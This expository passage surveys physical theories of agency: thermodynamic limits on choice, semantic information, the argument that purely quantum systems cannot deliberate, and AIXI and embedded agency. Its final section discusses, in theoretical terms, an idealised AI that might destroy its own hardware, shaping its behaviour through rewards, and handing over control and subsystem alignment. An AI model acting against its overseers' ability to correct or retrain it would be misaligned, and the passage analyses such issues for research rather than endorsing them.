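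The bound is extremely loose for everyday-sized objects. A gram of copper has a heat capacity of about 3 × 10²² k. If it is 1% hotter than its surroundings and r is again 0.01, the largest permitted N has about 10¹⁶ digits. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't noticeably restrict the menu of a person or a thermostat. The bound matters for objects of a few hundred atoms, and for larger ones only when they are extremely close to equilibrium.

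Rovelli doesn't show that the way A and W interact requires the information to be less than the entropy increase. He argues only that the information must come from somewhere, which is plausible but not a proof. The exact number of options therefore deserves less confidence than the claim that choosing is irreversible and needs some departure from equilibrium.

### Memory, clocks and equilibrium

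In Rovelli's account, memory has nearly the same structure as action. An agent leaves a trace on the world when it acts, and the world leaves a trace on a system that remembers. Both require partly separate systems, a past disequilibrium, and a thermalisation time long enough for the trace to last. Neither memories nor agents could exist in a fully thermalised world.

Rovelli points out in his seminars that a spectator imagined watching such a world is still using up free energy, meaning energy available to do work, to see and think. A spectator who was also at equilibrium could not watch. A clock's hands would jiggle back and forth at equilibrium, because a pendulum swings equally well in either direction of time, and a clock needs an escapement, which dissipates energy, to turn the swings into a steady count.

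A temperature difference is just one kind of disequilibrium, however. A charged laptop battery at room temperature holds enough chemical energy to run a chess program for hours. Rovelli's equations require ΔT because the model includes no other source of free energy. Real agents run on food, fuel, sunlight or electricity, and the general condition is that some source of free energy must exist.

Equilibrium is a long way off, which is fortunate for agents. The Sun has been burning for billions of years without approaching equilibrium. For every high-energy photon the Earth takes in from the Sun, it sends out about twenty low-energy ones, and everything that lives on the surface depends on this difference.

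### A choice without a goal

The hot body in Rovelli's model satisfies the formal description of an independent agent, since one macroscopic past leads to N possible futures. But it selects a part of the world at random, regardless of whether that part is valuable or dangerous, and it has no observations or policy. A warm stone in a stream behaves similarly. The model may explain how a macroscopic history can branch, and why it branches towards the future, without explaining why anything pursues a goal.

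Barzegar and colleagues object that Rovelli's notion of agency hardly differs from interaction, which leaves physicists little reason to use the word "agent". Their own definition requires an agent to model its environment, which excludes the hot body. The system must organise the information it stores and use the result in later interactions, so storage alone is not enough. At the lowest level, it only sorts its inputs into categories. At a higher level, its models feed back on one another, and above that it draws on stored patterns from its own history and may simulate situations it has never met.

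This is closer to what most people mean by an agent, although the threshold is very low. Barzegar and colleagues admit that it is somewhat counterintuitive to count two electrons as an agent, let alone one, and they are willing to consider raising the threshold. The thermodynamic limit would still apply under a stricter definition, because a system that uses stored information needs a memory, and lasting memories are impossible at equilibrium.

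The chess computer is a more awkward case for Rovelli because its program and the position on the board determine its move, so a description in those terms is closed. Rovelli accepts this, classes the computer as an internal agent, and holds that its choice produces no entropy. A real laptop gives off heat, but on this view the heat doesn't supply the information in the move, because the macroscopic description already contained it. For him, independent agency occurs only where the macroscopic description, including high-level concepts such as a person's values and memories, doesn't determine what happens.

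If psychologists learned to predict somebody's decisions perfectly from their beliefs and goals, the agent model would fit that person perfectly, but Rovelli would have to reclassify them as an internal agent, like the computer that controls the door. They had counted as independent because the agent model couldn't predict some of their behaviour. Rovelli's account and the agent model are therefore about different things. The account identifies what a coarse description can't predict, whereas the agent model is itself a coarse description, and a good one leaves little unpredicted.

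Rovelli has since put more weight on deliberation. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he was convinced by the philosopher's argument that branching macroscopic histories don't suffice to explain our sense that the future is open. The *Princeton seminars* return to the chess-playing laptop. Its move is determined in advance, but the laptop reaches it only by calculating what would follow from several different moves. For a system that deliberates, the future is open in the sense that the system examines alternatives and the outcome depends on that examination.

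This seems right, and it agrees with the earlier suggestion that an agent's options are the actions it evaluates. It also reverses the results of the 2020 model, since the laptop now has options and the hot body doesn't. Agency is still connected with heat, but now because anything that deliberates has to acquire and store information, which dissipates energy. This is a better reason than the bound on N to think agency is impossible at equilibrium, because it applies to systems that select actions for a reason.

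### Information that keeps a system going

None of this explains where goals come from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for a goal that no outside observer has to assign, and choose continued existence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. Correlation alone isn't enough. The temperature of any object in the sun carries information about the weather, but this usually makes no difference to how long the object lasts.

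We can test whether information matters to a system by scrambling it and seeing what happens. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble over the next year. If we move hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean under cool air, they are in much the same condition an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food to random places in the forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year. The information in a bird's memory greatly helps it survive, while rocks and hurricanes have little information of this kind, even though a hurricane, like a bird, is far from equilibrium.

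Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system maintains itself by its negative entropy, which is high when the system stays within a small range of states. They use this measure because living states are rare. For the bacterium *E. coli*, possible arrangements of the atoms outnumber living ones by a factor of roughly 2^46,000,000, so a system whose state could be almost anything is almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't mean a system is alive, since a bacterium frozen solid has low entropy too.

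They illustrate the definition with a simulated food-seeker in a row of five locations. The food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one location of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the middle three locations. Those cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so telling them apart takes about 1.37 bits. This is the agent's semantic information, and the remaining 0.95 bits are accurate but don't help it get food.

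Such information can yield far more energy than it takes to acquire. At temperature T, acquiring one bit generally takes at least kT ln 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places, when there is time to visit only one of them. One bit about its location then gains half a million joules on average. Where free energy is scattered, systems that can find it have an advantage, which helps explain why organisms have sense organs.

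Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent, so agency comes in degrees. An agent can also misuse its information. In a variation of the simulation, the agent moves away from food and dies sooner than it would without the information. Researchers have to choose the agent's boundary, the timescale and the range of starting conditions before they can measure semantic information, so the result depends on a reference frame of the kind Abel and colleagues describe. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the choices that give the most semantic information, which might identify agents automatically, but they leave this for future work.

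The definition works better for organisms than for machines. Scrambling a chess computer's information about the board would ruin its play, but the computer would last just as long. A thermostat's readings keep the room in a narrow range of states but do very little to preserve the thermostat. People sometimes give up their lives for something they value more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert correctly observe that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time. This explains why so many agents would share this aim, but we can't infer from it what else a particular agent is trying to do.

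### A machine that learns what its actions do

Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a physical agent that could have other goals. Their "causal agent" is a finite, localised system with sensors, actuators, a memory and a learning component. A low-entropy energy source keeps it in a steady state away from equilibrium, whereas Rovelli's hot body has no energy supply and cools down.

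This agent's observations differ thermodynamically from its actions because the world does work on a sensor, while an actuator does work on the world. Neither functions at equilibrium. A sensor gives accurate readings only if it starts with lower entropy than the unknown state it is measuring, just as a page must be fairly blank before anyone can write on it legibly. An actuator doesn't work if it is in thermal equilibrium with what it is supposed to control, because random thermal motion pushes the actuator around as much as it pushes anything else.

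In a simple example from Milburn and Shrapnel, a source fires particles at a small hill with either high or low energy. High-energy particles cross the hill and never return, while low-energy particles roll back. The source records which kind it fired and whether the particle came back, and its learning component receives a reward for each return. The source starts by firing both kinds equally often and gradually shifts to firing almost only low-energy particles. An even mix has an entropy of one bit per particle, while a mix with 99% low-energy particles has about 0.08 bits. The external power supply makes this reduction possible, and a rise in the environment's entropy offsets it.

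An outside observer who cannot see the device's records finds that its emissions have become more orderly and that it now heats its surroundings less. This description is thermodynamically correct but includes no learning or goal. Someone who can see the records can describe the same device as having learned that low-energy particles come back. An agent can therefore be lost by coarse-graining too much as well as too little. The agent description needs the internal records, which a purely thermodynamic summary omits and which are hard to pick out in a list of every particle's position.

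The designer gave the system in this example its goal by choosing what to reward. If the designer rewarded it for particles that crossed the hill, the same hardware with the same power supply would learn to fire high-energy particles. Thermodynamics sets conditions on pursuing any goal, but in this case it doesn't restrict which goal the designer chooses.

Thermodynamics may also limit how well an agent can perform. Evans and colleagues argue that no physical learning machine can be perfect, because reducing the entropy of its output to zero would violate the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no finite process can cool a system to absolute zero. Sensors and actuators cannot be perfect either, because holding them exactly in their ready state would require an energy source with zero entropy. Some error always remains, although a better energy supply can make it very small.

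This gives the inexactness claim some physical support. An agent model in which a device always turns the heat on below 19 degrees will sooner or later be wrong about any real device. But the argument applies only to models that leave no room for error. A model in which the device turns the heat on with a probability of 99.9999% could be exactly right as far as thermodynamics is concerned.

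## Why a fully quantum system may be unable to act as an agent

An agent needs free energy, but free energy may not be enough. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (October 2025), Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell of Chapman University argue that agents have to copy information, and that a system whose behaviour is entirely quantum mechanical can do this only in special cases.

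### An agent has to copy

Adlam and colleagues set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a world-model (an internal representation that it uses to predict the results of its actions), use this model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility.

The walker with the umbrella does all of this by reading a forecast, using it once to imagine going out without the umbrella and again to imagine taking it, then acting on the comparison. This involves copying, though nobody would normally call it that. Information about the weather passes from the world into the walker's head, and from there into two separate calculations, while also remaining where it was before.

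Quantum information behaves differently. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, whose state we write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², where |α|² + |β|² = 1. The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form a basis, a set of states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. There are many other bases, such as the one made up of |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

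An isolated quantum system evolves linearly. If |0⟩ becomes A and |1⟩ becomes B, then the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ becomes αA + βB. Adlam and colleagues call a system "purely quantum" if it always evolves this way, reversibly and without collapse or decoherence. (Decoherence is the process by which contact with many other degrees of freedom makes a quantum system behave as if it had definite classical states.) They mostly assume that the environment is purely quantum too. No basis is special under these conditions, so the agent can't know in advance that the qubits it encounters will all be in |0⟩ or |1⟩.

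The no-cloning theorem shows why this matters. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit |R⟩:

|0⟩|R⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|R⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Linearity then determines what it does to a superposition:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|R⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two genuine copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results agree only if α or β is zero. A machine can therefore copy a state perfectly if its designer knows which basis the state belongs to, but no machine can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state.

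A quantum agent cannot copy an unknown state, which makes it hard to build a world-model. The agent could swap the state into its memory, but the state would then no longer be in the environment, and the agent could not learn from it what its actions would do there. Comparing two actions on a model also requires two copies of it, because trying one action changes the state. The agent could undo the trial to get the state back, but that would erase the result. Applying both actions in superposition to a single copy doesn't help either, because nothing in the combined state marks which outcome came from which action.

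A common technique in quantum computing partly gets around this. The programmer runs a calculation, copies the answer to a spare qubit and then runs the calculation backwards, which leaves the original state intact as long as the answer is definitely 0 or definitely 1. An agent might therefore need to copy only its verdict on each action, not its whole world-model. For an arbitrary unknown state, however, the verdict is usually a superposition, which the agent can't copy either.

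### Choosing with unlimited copies

Adlam and colleagues next make things much easier for the agent. They put it in an environment that contains unlimited copies of the same unknown state |ψ⟩, so it can build models and test actions on them. Its goal is to turn one of these qubits into |0⟩, and it has two possible actions, U₁ and U₂. It tries each on a separate copy:

U₁|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and U₂|ψ⟩ = c|0⟩ + d|1⟩.

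It should then apply whichever action got closer to |0⟩ to a third copy. If the test qubits come out as |0⟩|1⟩, it should apply U₁, and if they come out as |1⟩|0⟩, it should apply U₂. Those two rules and linearity determine most of what happens in every other case:

ad |0⟩|1⟩ U₁|ψ⟩ + bc |1⟩|0⟩ U₂|ψ⟩ + (terms for ties).

If U₁ is the better action, the agent should apply U₁ alone, but this sum also contains U₂ unless b or c is zero. Adlam and colleagues show that no way of handling ties removes the unwanted part in general, so no quantum operation always selects the better action.

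In the worked example, the agent can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. If |ψ⟩ is |1⟩, testing the first action gives |1⟩ and testing the flip gives |0⟩. The better action is clear, so the agent flips the third qubit and reaches its goal with certainty. It also succeeds with certainty if |ψ⟩ is |0⟩.

Now suppose |ψ⟩ has a weight of 3/4 on |0⟩ and 1/4 on |1⟩. The agent's verdict is a superposition of several possibilities:

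| Verdict from the test qubits | Weight | What happens to the third qubit | Chance of then finding 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving it alone is better | 9/16 | Stays as it is | 3/4 |
| Flipping is better | 1/16 | Flips | 1/4 |
| Tie | 6/16 | Undergoes an equal superposition of both actions | 1/2 |

The weighted sum of the chances is 0.625. This is the fidelity of the result, the probability that it passes a test for being |0⟩. If the agent had left the qubit alone, the fidelity would have been 0.75, so deliberating lowered it.

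An experimenter who measured both test qubits and followed the same rule would also average 0.625, because measuring the test qubits doesn't change the average state of the third one. The score therefore isn't a penalty for being quantum. But the experimenter gets a definite verdict each time, while the quantum circuit leaves the third qubit entangled with the test qubits, so the third qubit has no state of its own. Adlam and colleagues conclude that the circuit hasn't chosen a single best action, even if the result is close to the target.

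The circuit also makes poor use of its unlimited copies. Suppose it used 11 copies of |ψ⟩, leaving the final qubit alone if most were 0 and flipping it if most were 1. This is still a purely quantum operation, with no measurement or collapse. For the same state, it would put about 97% of the weight on the right action, giving a fidelity of about 0.733. With 101 copies, the fidelity would be almost exactly 0.75, the best that either action can achieve. A state with nearly equal weights would require more copies, but then choosing the wrong action would barely lower the fidelity.

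Linearity therefore rules out a perfect choice but still allows a very reliable one. Adlam and colleagues say that an agent needn't always take the best action, as long as it can do so reliably. An agent with enough copies seems to meet that standard, unless we also require its choice to be definite.

This doesn't help quantum agents much in practice, because environments rarely supply hundreds of identical qubits in an unknown state. An environment that did would also be rather classical already, because having many copies makes different states easier to tell apart. Physicists measure how similar two states are by their overlap, which is 0 for states that can be told apart with certainty and 1 for identical states. Two states with an overlap of 0.9 are hard to tell apart given only one copy. But the overlap between a hundred copies of one and a hundred of the other is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003,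 so an agent could tell the two collections apart almost perfectly.

### Imperfect copies

An agent with only one original can still make approximate copies. The best machine for making two copies of an arbitrary qubit gives each a fidelity of 5/6 to the original. For M copies, the limit is (2M + 1)/(3M), which is 0.78 for three copies, 0.70 for ten, and approaches 2/3 as M grows. The copies therefore get worse as the agent compares more actions. For comparison, a qubit in a random state has an average fidelity of 1/2, so keeping the original and pairing it with a random qubit already gives an average of 3/4. The agent also needs a supply of blank qubits in a known state, which Adlam and colleagues doubt a purely quantum agent would have.

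An agent can make better copies when it has more originals. With 98 originals, it can make any number of copies, each with a fidelity of 0.99. The difficulty is therefore greatest for an agent that encounters each unknown state only once.

Adlam and colleagues tested four circuits on 26 states, spread symmetrically over the possible states of a qubit. In one version of the test, a circuit received perfect copies of each state, and in the other it received imperfect clones made from a single original.

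| Actions the circuit tests | Average fidelity with perfect copies | Average fidelity with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping only | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Leaving alone, flipping | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Leaving alone, flipping, Hadamard (turns 0 into an equal superposition) | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Leaving alone, three rotated versions of the flip | 0.659 | 0.658 |

They regard these results as only slightly better than the 1/2 expected from a random state. But an ideal chooser that knew each state exactly, and could only flip it or leave it alone, would average just 0.74 on the same 26 states, so the simple circuits get about 70% of the available improvement. With perfect copies, the circuit that tests only flipping does exactly as well as the one that tests both actions. The second test therefore adds nothing, which is more damaging to the case for quantum deliberation than the low scores.

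The clones perform almost as well as perfect copies because they are entangled and the circuit exploits their correlations. Adlam and colleagues therefore deny that a circuit working on clones is deliberating over separate world-models. They tried only a few circuit designs and leave open whether better ones exist, though the majority vote described above is better when perfect copies are plentiful.

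### Where a known basis comes from

All these difficulties disappear if the agent knows the basis. If every qubit it meets is in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and its actions turn such states into one another, it can make perfect copies, test each action and choose the best one with certainty. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit of quantum agency.

In nature, a known basis usually comes from decoherence. Sunlight and air molecules constantly bounce off a grain of dust, and each one carries away some information about where the grain is. If the grain starts in a superposition of positions |i⟩ with coefficients cᵢ, and its surroundings start in a state |E₀⟩, the combined state changes as follows:

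sum over i of cᵢ|i⟩|E₀⟩ → sum over i of cᵢ|i⟩|Eᵢ⟩.

The surroundings end up in a different state |Eᵢ⟩ for each position. Once these states barely overlap, interference between the positions becomes practically undetectable, and the grain behaves as if it were in just one position, with probability |cᵢ|² for position i. The same happens to chairs, raindrops and brains, so large objects have fairly definite positions. An agent designed to copy information about position will succeed with nearly everything it meets.

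This explains why the argument doesn't exclude agents in the many-worlds interpretation, in which the universe never collapses and always evolves linearly. Agents there live in branches that decoherence has separated, and they can copy records within their own branch. They have the preferred basis that a purely quantum agent lacks, even though the whole universe follows a linear law. The boundary of the regime also seems gradual, since the overlap between different |Eᵢ⟩ shrinks as more light and air hit the grain but needn't reach exactly zero.

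In one of the few published responses to the argument about agency, *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?*, Ghose (2026) accepts the argument and extends it to evolution. Natural selection doesn't involve deliberation, but it requires stable genetic records that organisms can copy with occasional errors, and a system without a preferred basis has no such records. Ghose also notes that decoherence explains why records exist in a particular basis, but not why one outcome occurs rather than another.

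It is less clear whether decoherence comes before agents. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, argues that the physical constitution of a class of agents determines which quantities can become classically robust, and that decoherence then stabilises those quantities. On this view, no basis exists independently of all observers for agents to inherit. This needn't contradict the no-cloning argument, because the material an agent is made of could favour a basis before the agent makes any decisions. But Evans's view makes it harder to treat the classical world as already complete before agents appear.

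### A known basis without decoherence

An engineer can also supply a basis directly. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) ran simple agents as reversible circuits on an IBM quantum processor. They were studying what counts as an observer in quantum theory, but their experiment also helps separate the need for a basis from the need for decoherence.

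Their most elaborate agent records a qubit as 0 or 1 in its memory, then bets that a second reading will give 1 after a known rotation changes the qubit. The probability of a 1 is 1/4 if the first reading was 0 and 3/4 if it was 1. The stake must be at least as large as this probability, so the best policy is to stake 1/4 after a 0 and 3/4 after a 1. On the IBM processor, the agent's records showed the correct stake about 92% of the time after a 0 and 99% after a 1.

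Laux and Cavalcanti tested whether the agent had stayed coherent by giving it one half of an entangled pair of qubits. In some runs they read its memory, and in others they reversed everything it had done and then measured its qubit. They combined these results with measurements of the pair's other qubit into a single score. The score can't exceed 0 if every observation is an absolute event and free choices affect nothing outside their own future, but quantum theory allows a score of up to 0.83. The betting agent scored 0.31, and a simpler agent that only switched a second qubit on or off scored 0.47. All the qubits were on one chip, so the test had loopholes, but the scores indicate that the agents kept some of their coherence while they recorded information and acted on it.

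The betting agent doesn't satisfy the three conditions, because it never compares actions and follows a policy that Laux and Cavalcanti worked out beforehand. Still, it suggests that a system can store records and act on them without decohering if someone has fixed a basis. Adlam and colleagues would count that basis as a classical resource. They expect a quantum computer to simulate an agent only if it relies heavily on classical equipment to prepare its inputs. They think it would fail if it had to sample an environment with no preferred basis.

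### What the definition of an agent excludes

The conclusion depends heavily on the demanding definition of agency. A thermostat applies a fixed rule to its latest reading and never compares two actions. A purely quantum system could carry out such a rule exactly, because a single calculation needs no copying. Someone who regards thermostats as agents could therefore accept every step of the argument and still reject the claim in the paper's title.

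Adlam and colleagues defend their definition because it describes human deliberation. They also consider a system that looks up the right action in a table without modelling anything, but reply that such a table would be impossibly large in a complex environment. They cite theorems that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world-model. These arguments are convincing for people and robot taxis, but they don't show that a small quantum device in a simple environment needs to deliberate.

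They also exclude any device that can reset a qubit to |0⟩ whatever its initial state. Such a device would always achieve the goal without having to choose, whereas an agent by their definition has a limited set of actions, none of which is guaranteed to work. This rule is reasonable for a test of deliberation, but it means that a system can fail to be an agent in their sense and still bring about a particular result better than any of their circuits.

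Much of the research on "quantum agents" is about other kinds of system. In *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (2020), Brodutch, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues saw no reason in principle to rule out fully quantum agents with coherent memories, and extended measurement theory to cover them. In *Information gain and measurement disturbance for quantum agents* (2024), Pang, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues found that such an agent can sometimes learn more about a system than any classical measurement would reveal, but that doing so disturbs the system more. These results concern observation, so they are compatible with the claim that the agent couldn't deliberate about what it had observed.

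Other proposals include classical parts from the start. *Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) had already used the no-cloning theorem to argue that a quantum agent couldn't freely copy its own program to inspect it or plan ahead, but the agent it describes measures its environment and receives classical data. Milburn and Shrapnel's project, described in FQXi's *Are Quantum agents possible?*, aimed to show that quantum agents can outperform classical ones despite noise and decoherence, and it treats every agent as an open system that interacts with its surroundings. According to Schmidtke's *Can a quantum system have agency?* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Müller and the physicist Hans Briegel regard quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency. If that indeterminism comes from measurement or collapse, their agents aren't purely quantum either.

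### Quantum memory and wasted heat

The most striking evidence for quantum agents is about energy. Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proved in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* that an agent with quantum memory can sometimes follow a strategy while wasting less energy as heat than any classical agent. The agents they consider must answer each input before seeing the next, taking past inputs and answers into account.

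In their example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice either "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?", chosen at random. If he asks the same question twice in a row, she must give the same answer. If he switches, her answer must be random. A classical Alice has to remember the last question and her answer to it, which takes two bits. But Bob repeats himself only half the time, so on average those two bits contain half a bit of information about her next answer. The other 1.5 bits are wasted, and as a result she must dissipate at least 1.5 kT ln 2 of heat per answer.

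A quantum Alice needs only one qubit. After answering the question about hunger, she keeps the qubit in |0⟩ for yes or |1⟩ for no. After the question about sheep, she keeps it in |+⟩ or |−⟩. To answer the next question, she in effect measures the qubit in that question's basis. Her answer is the same as before if the question is repeated and random if it changes. She stores only one bit's worth of information about the past, so her waste heat falls to 0.5 kT ln 2 per answer. The total work per answer halves, from 2 kT ln 2 to kT ln 2.

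For some other strategies, the memory a quantum agent saves grows without limit as the task requires finer distinctions. A quantum agent has an advantage only if the best classical agent has two memory states that no series of questions could tell apart with certainty. The classical agent's recent inputs and answers must also give some information about which of these states it is in. A quantum agent can then store less by representing the two as overlapping states. According to *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025), altering a strategy can also make it require more memory from a classical agent but less from a quantum one.

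This is consistent with the no-cloning argument. Alice's questions and answers are classical, so she knows the basis of everything that passes between her and Bob. She also receives her strategy in advance and never has to work out which answer would be best, so in Adlam and colleagues' terms she is closer to a thermostat with a memory than to a walker deciding whether to use an umbrella.

Still, the two results suggest a trade-off. Quantum Alice dissipates less heat because her memory states overlap, but nobody can copy overlapping states perfectly. To imagine her answer to each of Bob's possible questions before he asked, she would have to use her memory twice, which would require a second copy of a qubit that might be in |0⟩ or |+⟩. Classical Alice can copy her two bits as often as she likes, but she dissipates an extra kT ln 2 of heat with every answer.

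## Idealised agents that stand outside their world

Quantum Alice follows a strategy that somebody else worked out for her. Much of AI theory instead starts with an agent that could work out a good strategy for almost any world, and leaves open what that agent would be made of. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses as a formal ideal. Because AIXI is defined exactly, we can identify where it departs from physics.

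### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It isn't given a model of its world, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simple worlds, which need shorter programs, count for much more than complicated ones. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its experience so far, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over all future steps.

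Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the choice at step k as

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The final sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This means that a universal computer U, running q and receiving the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly those observations and rewards. The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI averages over what it might see next and assumes that it will choose well once it has seen it.

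Suppose AIXI can pull lever A or lever B, has two pulls left, and has ruled out all but two programs. In the first, which is 10 bits long, A always gives a reward of 1 and B gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, A gives nothing and B always gives a reward of 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Pulling either lever reveals which program is right, and AIXI can then use the better lever for its last pull. Starting with A has an expected total reward of 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2, and starting with B has an expected total reward of 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0, so AIXI pulls A.

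Someone who already knew that B gives a reward of 3 would beat AIXI here. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted in this way. It also learns quickly if the true world is one of the programs it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this condition, a "grain of truth". When the condition holds, AIXI's predictions converge on the truth, and the upper bound on its total prediction error grows only in proportion to the length of the true program.

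### The boundary in the formula

The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) sets the agent boundary by making the actions inputs to the world, so no program q produces them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a machine that reads actions from one one-way tape and writes observations and rewards on another. AIXI's calculations take place on neither tape and use no time, memory or energy in any of the worlds it considers.

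A physical robot has no such tapes. The signal to its motors is a current in a wire, which other currents can disturb, and its calculations heat the room. Its processor obeys the same physical laws as its surroundings. An engineer can decide that everything inside the casing is the agent, but this is a choice of reference frame that physics does not enforce.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Demski and Garrabrant call such a player Alexei. His counterpart, Emmy, is an embedded agent: she is part of the world she models and acts on, and is made of the same material. Alexei can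 try different inputs to the game and compare the results. Emmy also wants to choose the best action, but her action is just another fact about the world.

### Worlds that AIXI leaves out

No computer can run AIXI, because weighing the programs requires determining which of them will eventually output what AIXI has observed. Some programs run forever without doing so, and no general method can identify them all.

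AIXI's list of possible worlds includes only those that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. The list therefore leaves out any world that contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs meet, neither has a "grain of truth", meaning that the world it is in is missing from its list, so their predictions of each other are not guaranteed to improve.

Adding the missing worlds is hard because each addition can require another. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each keep a list of strategies that the other might follow. Player 1's best response to the strategies on its list may not be on player 2's list. If player 2 adds it, player 2's own best response may change to something that isn't on player 1's list, so player 1 has to add that, and so on. A solution needs each player's list to already contain the other player's best response.

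An agent inside the world also can't store the world's full state. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A world made up of that memory and even one other bit has twice as many, so the memory can't hold a different record for each. Emmy might know laws of physics that fit on a page, but she couldn't store all the detail she would need to apply them exactly. She has to use a coarse-grained model, which isn't exactly true, and AIXI's guarantees don't cover an agent that starts with no exactly true hypothesis.

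### The anvil problem and the fixed policy

A robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens. In every world AIXI considers, its actions come from outside that world, so nothing that happens there can stop it from choosing actions or change how it chooses them. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) lists three signs of this limitation: AIXI assumes it is immortal, it cares only about its own inputs, and it has no notion of improving itself.

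Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's mathematics allows for interactions that stop after a finite time, which gives AIXI something like a concept of its own end. In the formula above, a program that stops before step m adds nothing to an action's score, so AIXI treats the end of its observations like a future without reward. It would avoid this end if the alternatives offered positive rewards, and seek it if they offered only negative ones. But AIXI can't learn from experience what ends its observations, because it observes nothing afterwards. None of its hypotheses describe the anvil ending its observations by crushing the processor that computes its actions.

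In a dialogue in Bensinger's post, a defender of AIXI proposes to solve the problem with rewards. The trainers could reduce AIXI's reward when it lifts the anvil and raise it when it moves away from a volcano. AIXI would then learn to avoid danger without understanding death. This might work well for dangers that the trainers foresee or that resemble ones they have covered. It offers less protection against unfamiliar dangers, which an agent that understood its own hardware could recognise without training.

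In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions that AIXI might also be repaired by redefining how it behaves after a history that contains actions it wouldn't have chosen. A slightly damaged robot produces such histories because its motors don't do what it decided. AIXI might then learn from minor injuries that its actions depend on the state of its hardware.

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint criticises the agent model more generally for letting the environment change while assuming a fixed policy. This assumption is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which normally runs the same program for years. It works less well for people. Someone who puts off a tax return may assume that they will be just as willing to do it next week, but procrastinating strengthens the habit. Flint also worries that designers who assume an AI system must contain an unchanging decision algorithm will expect to hand over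 control at a single moment, and will think they must solve every problem before then. Other designs might not require this.

Some of this criticism can be answered by letting the policy depend on the agent's whole history, including its own past actions. An agent that learns or forms habits can then follow one fixed policy throughout its life, as AIXI does, and even the procrastinator's growing reluctance fits into such a policy. The criticism has more force when a change doesn't pass through the agent's observations and actions, as when a cosmic ray or an anvil hits the system, or an engineer retrains it. One could extend the agent model to allow for these changes, but as Flint points out, if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems about learning and planning no longer apply.

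### Four problems for an agent inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use the differences between Alexei and Emmy to divide the subject into four areas, which overlap considerably.

| What AIXI has | What an embedded agent has | Area of research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed channels for actions and observations | No clear line between its choice and other events | Decision theory |
| Room for every possible world | Less memory than the world it models | Embedded world-models |
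| A policy that nothing can alter | The ability to change itself or build a successor | Robust delegation |
| No parts | Parts that may work against one another | Subsystem alignment |

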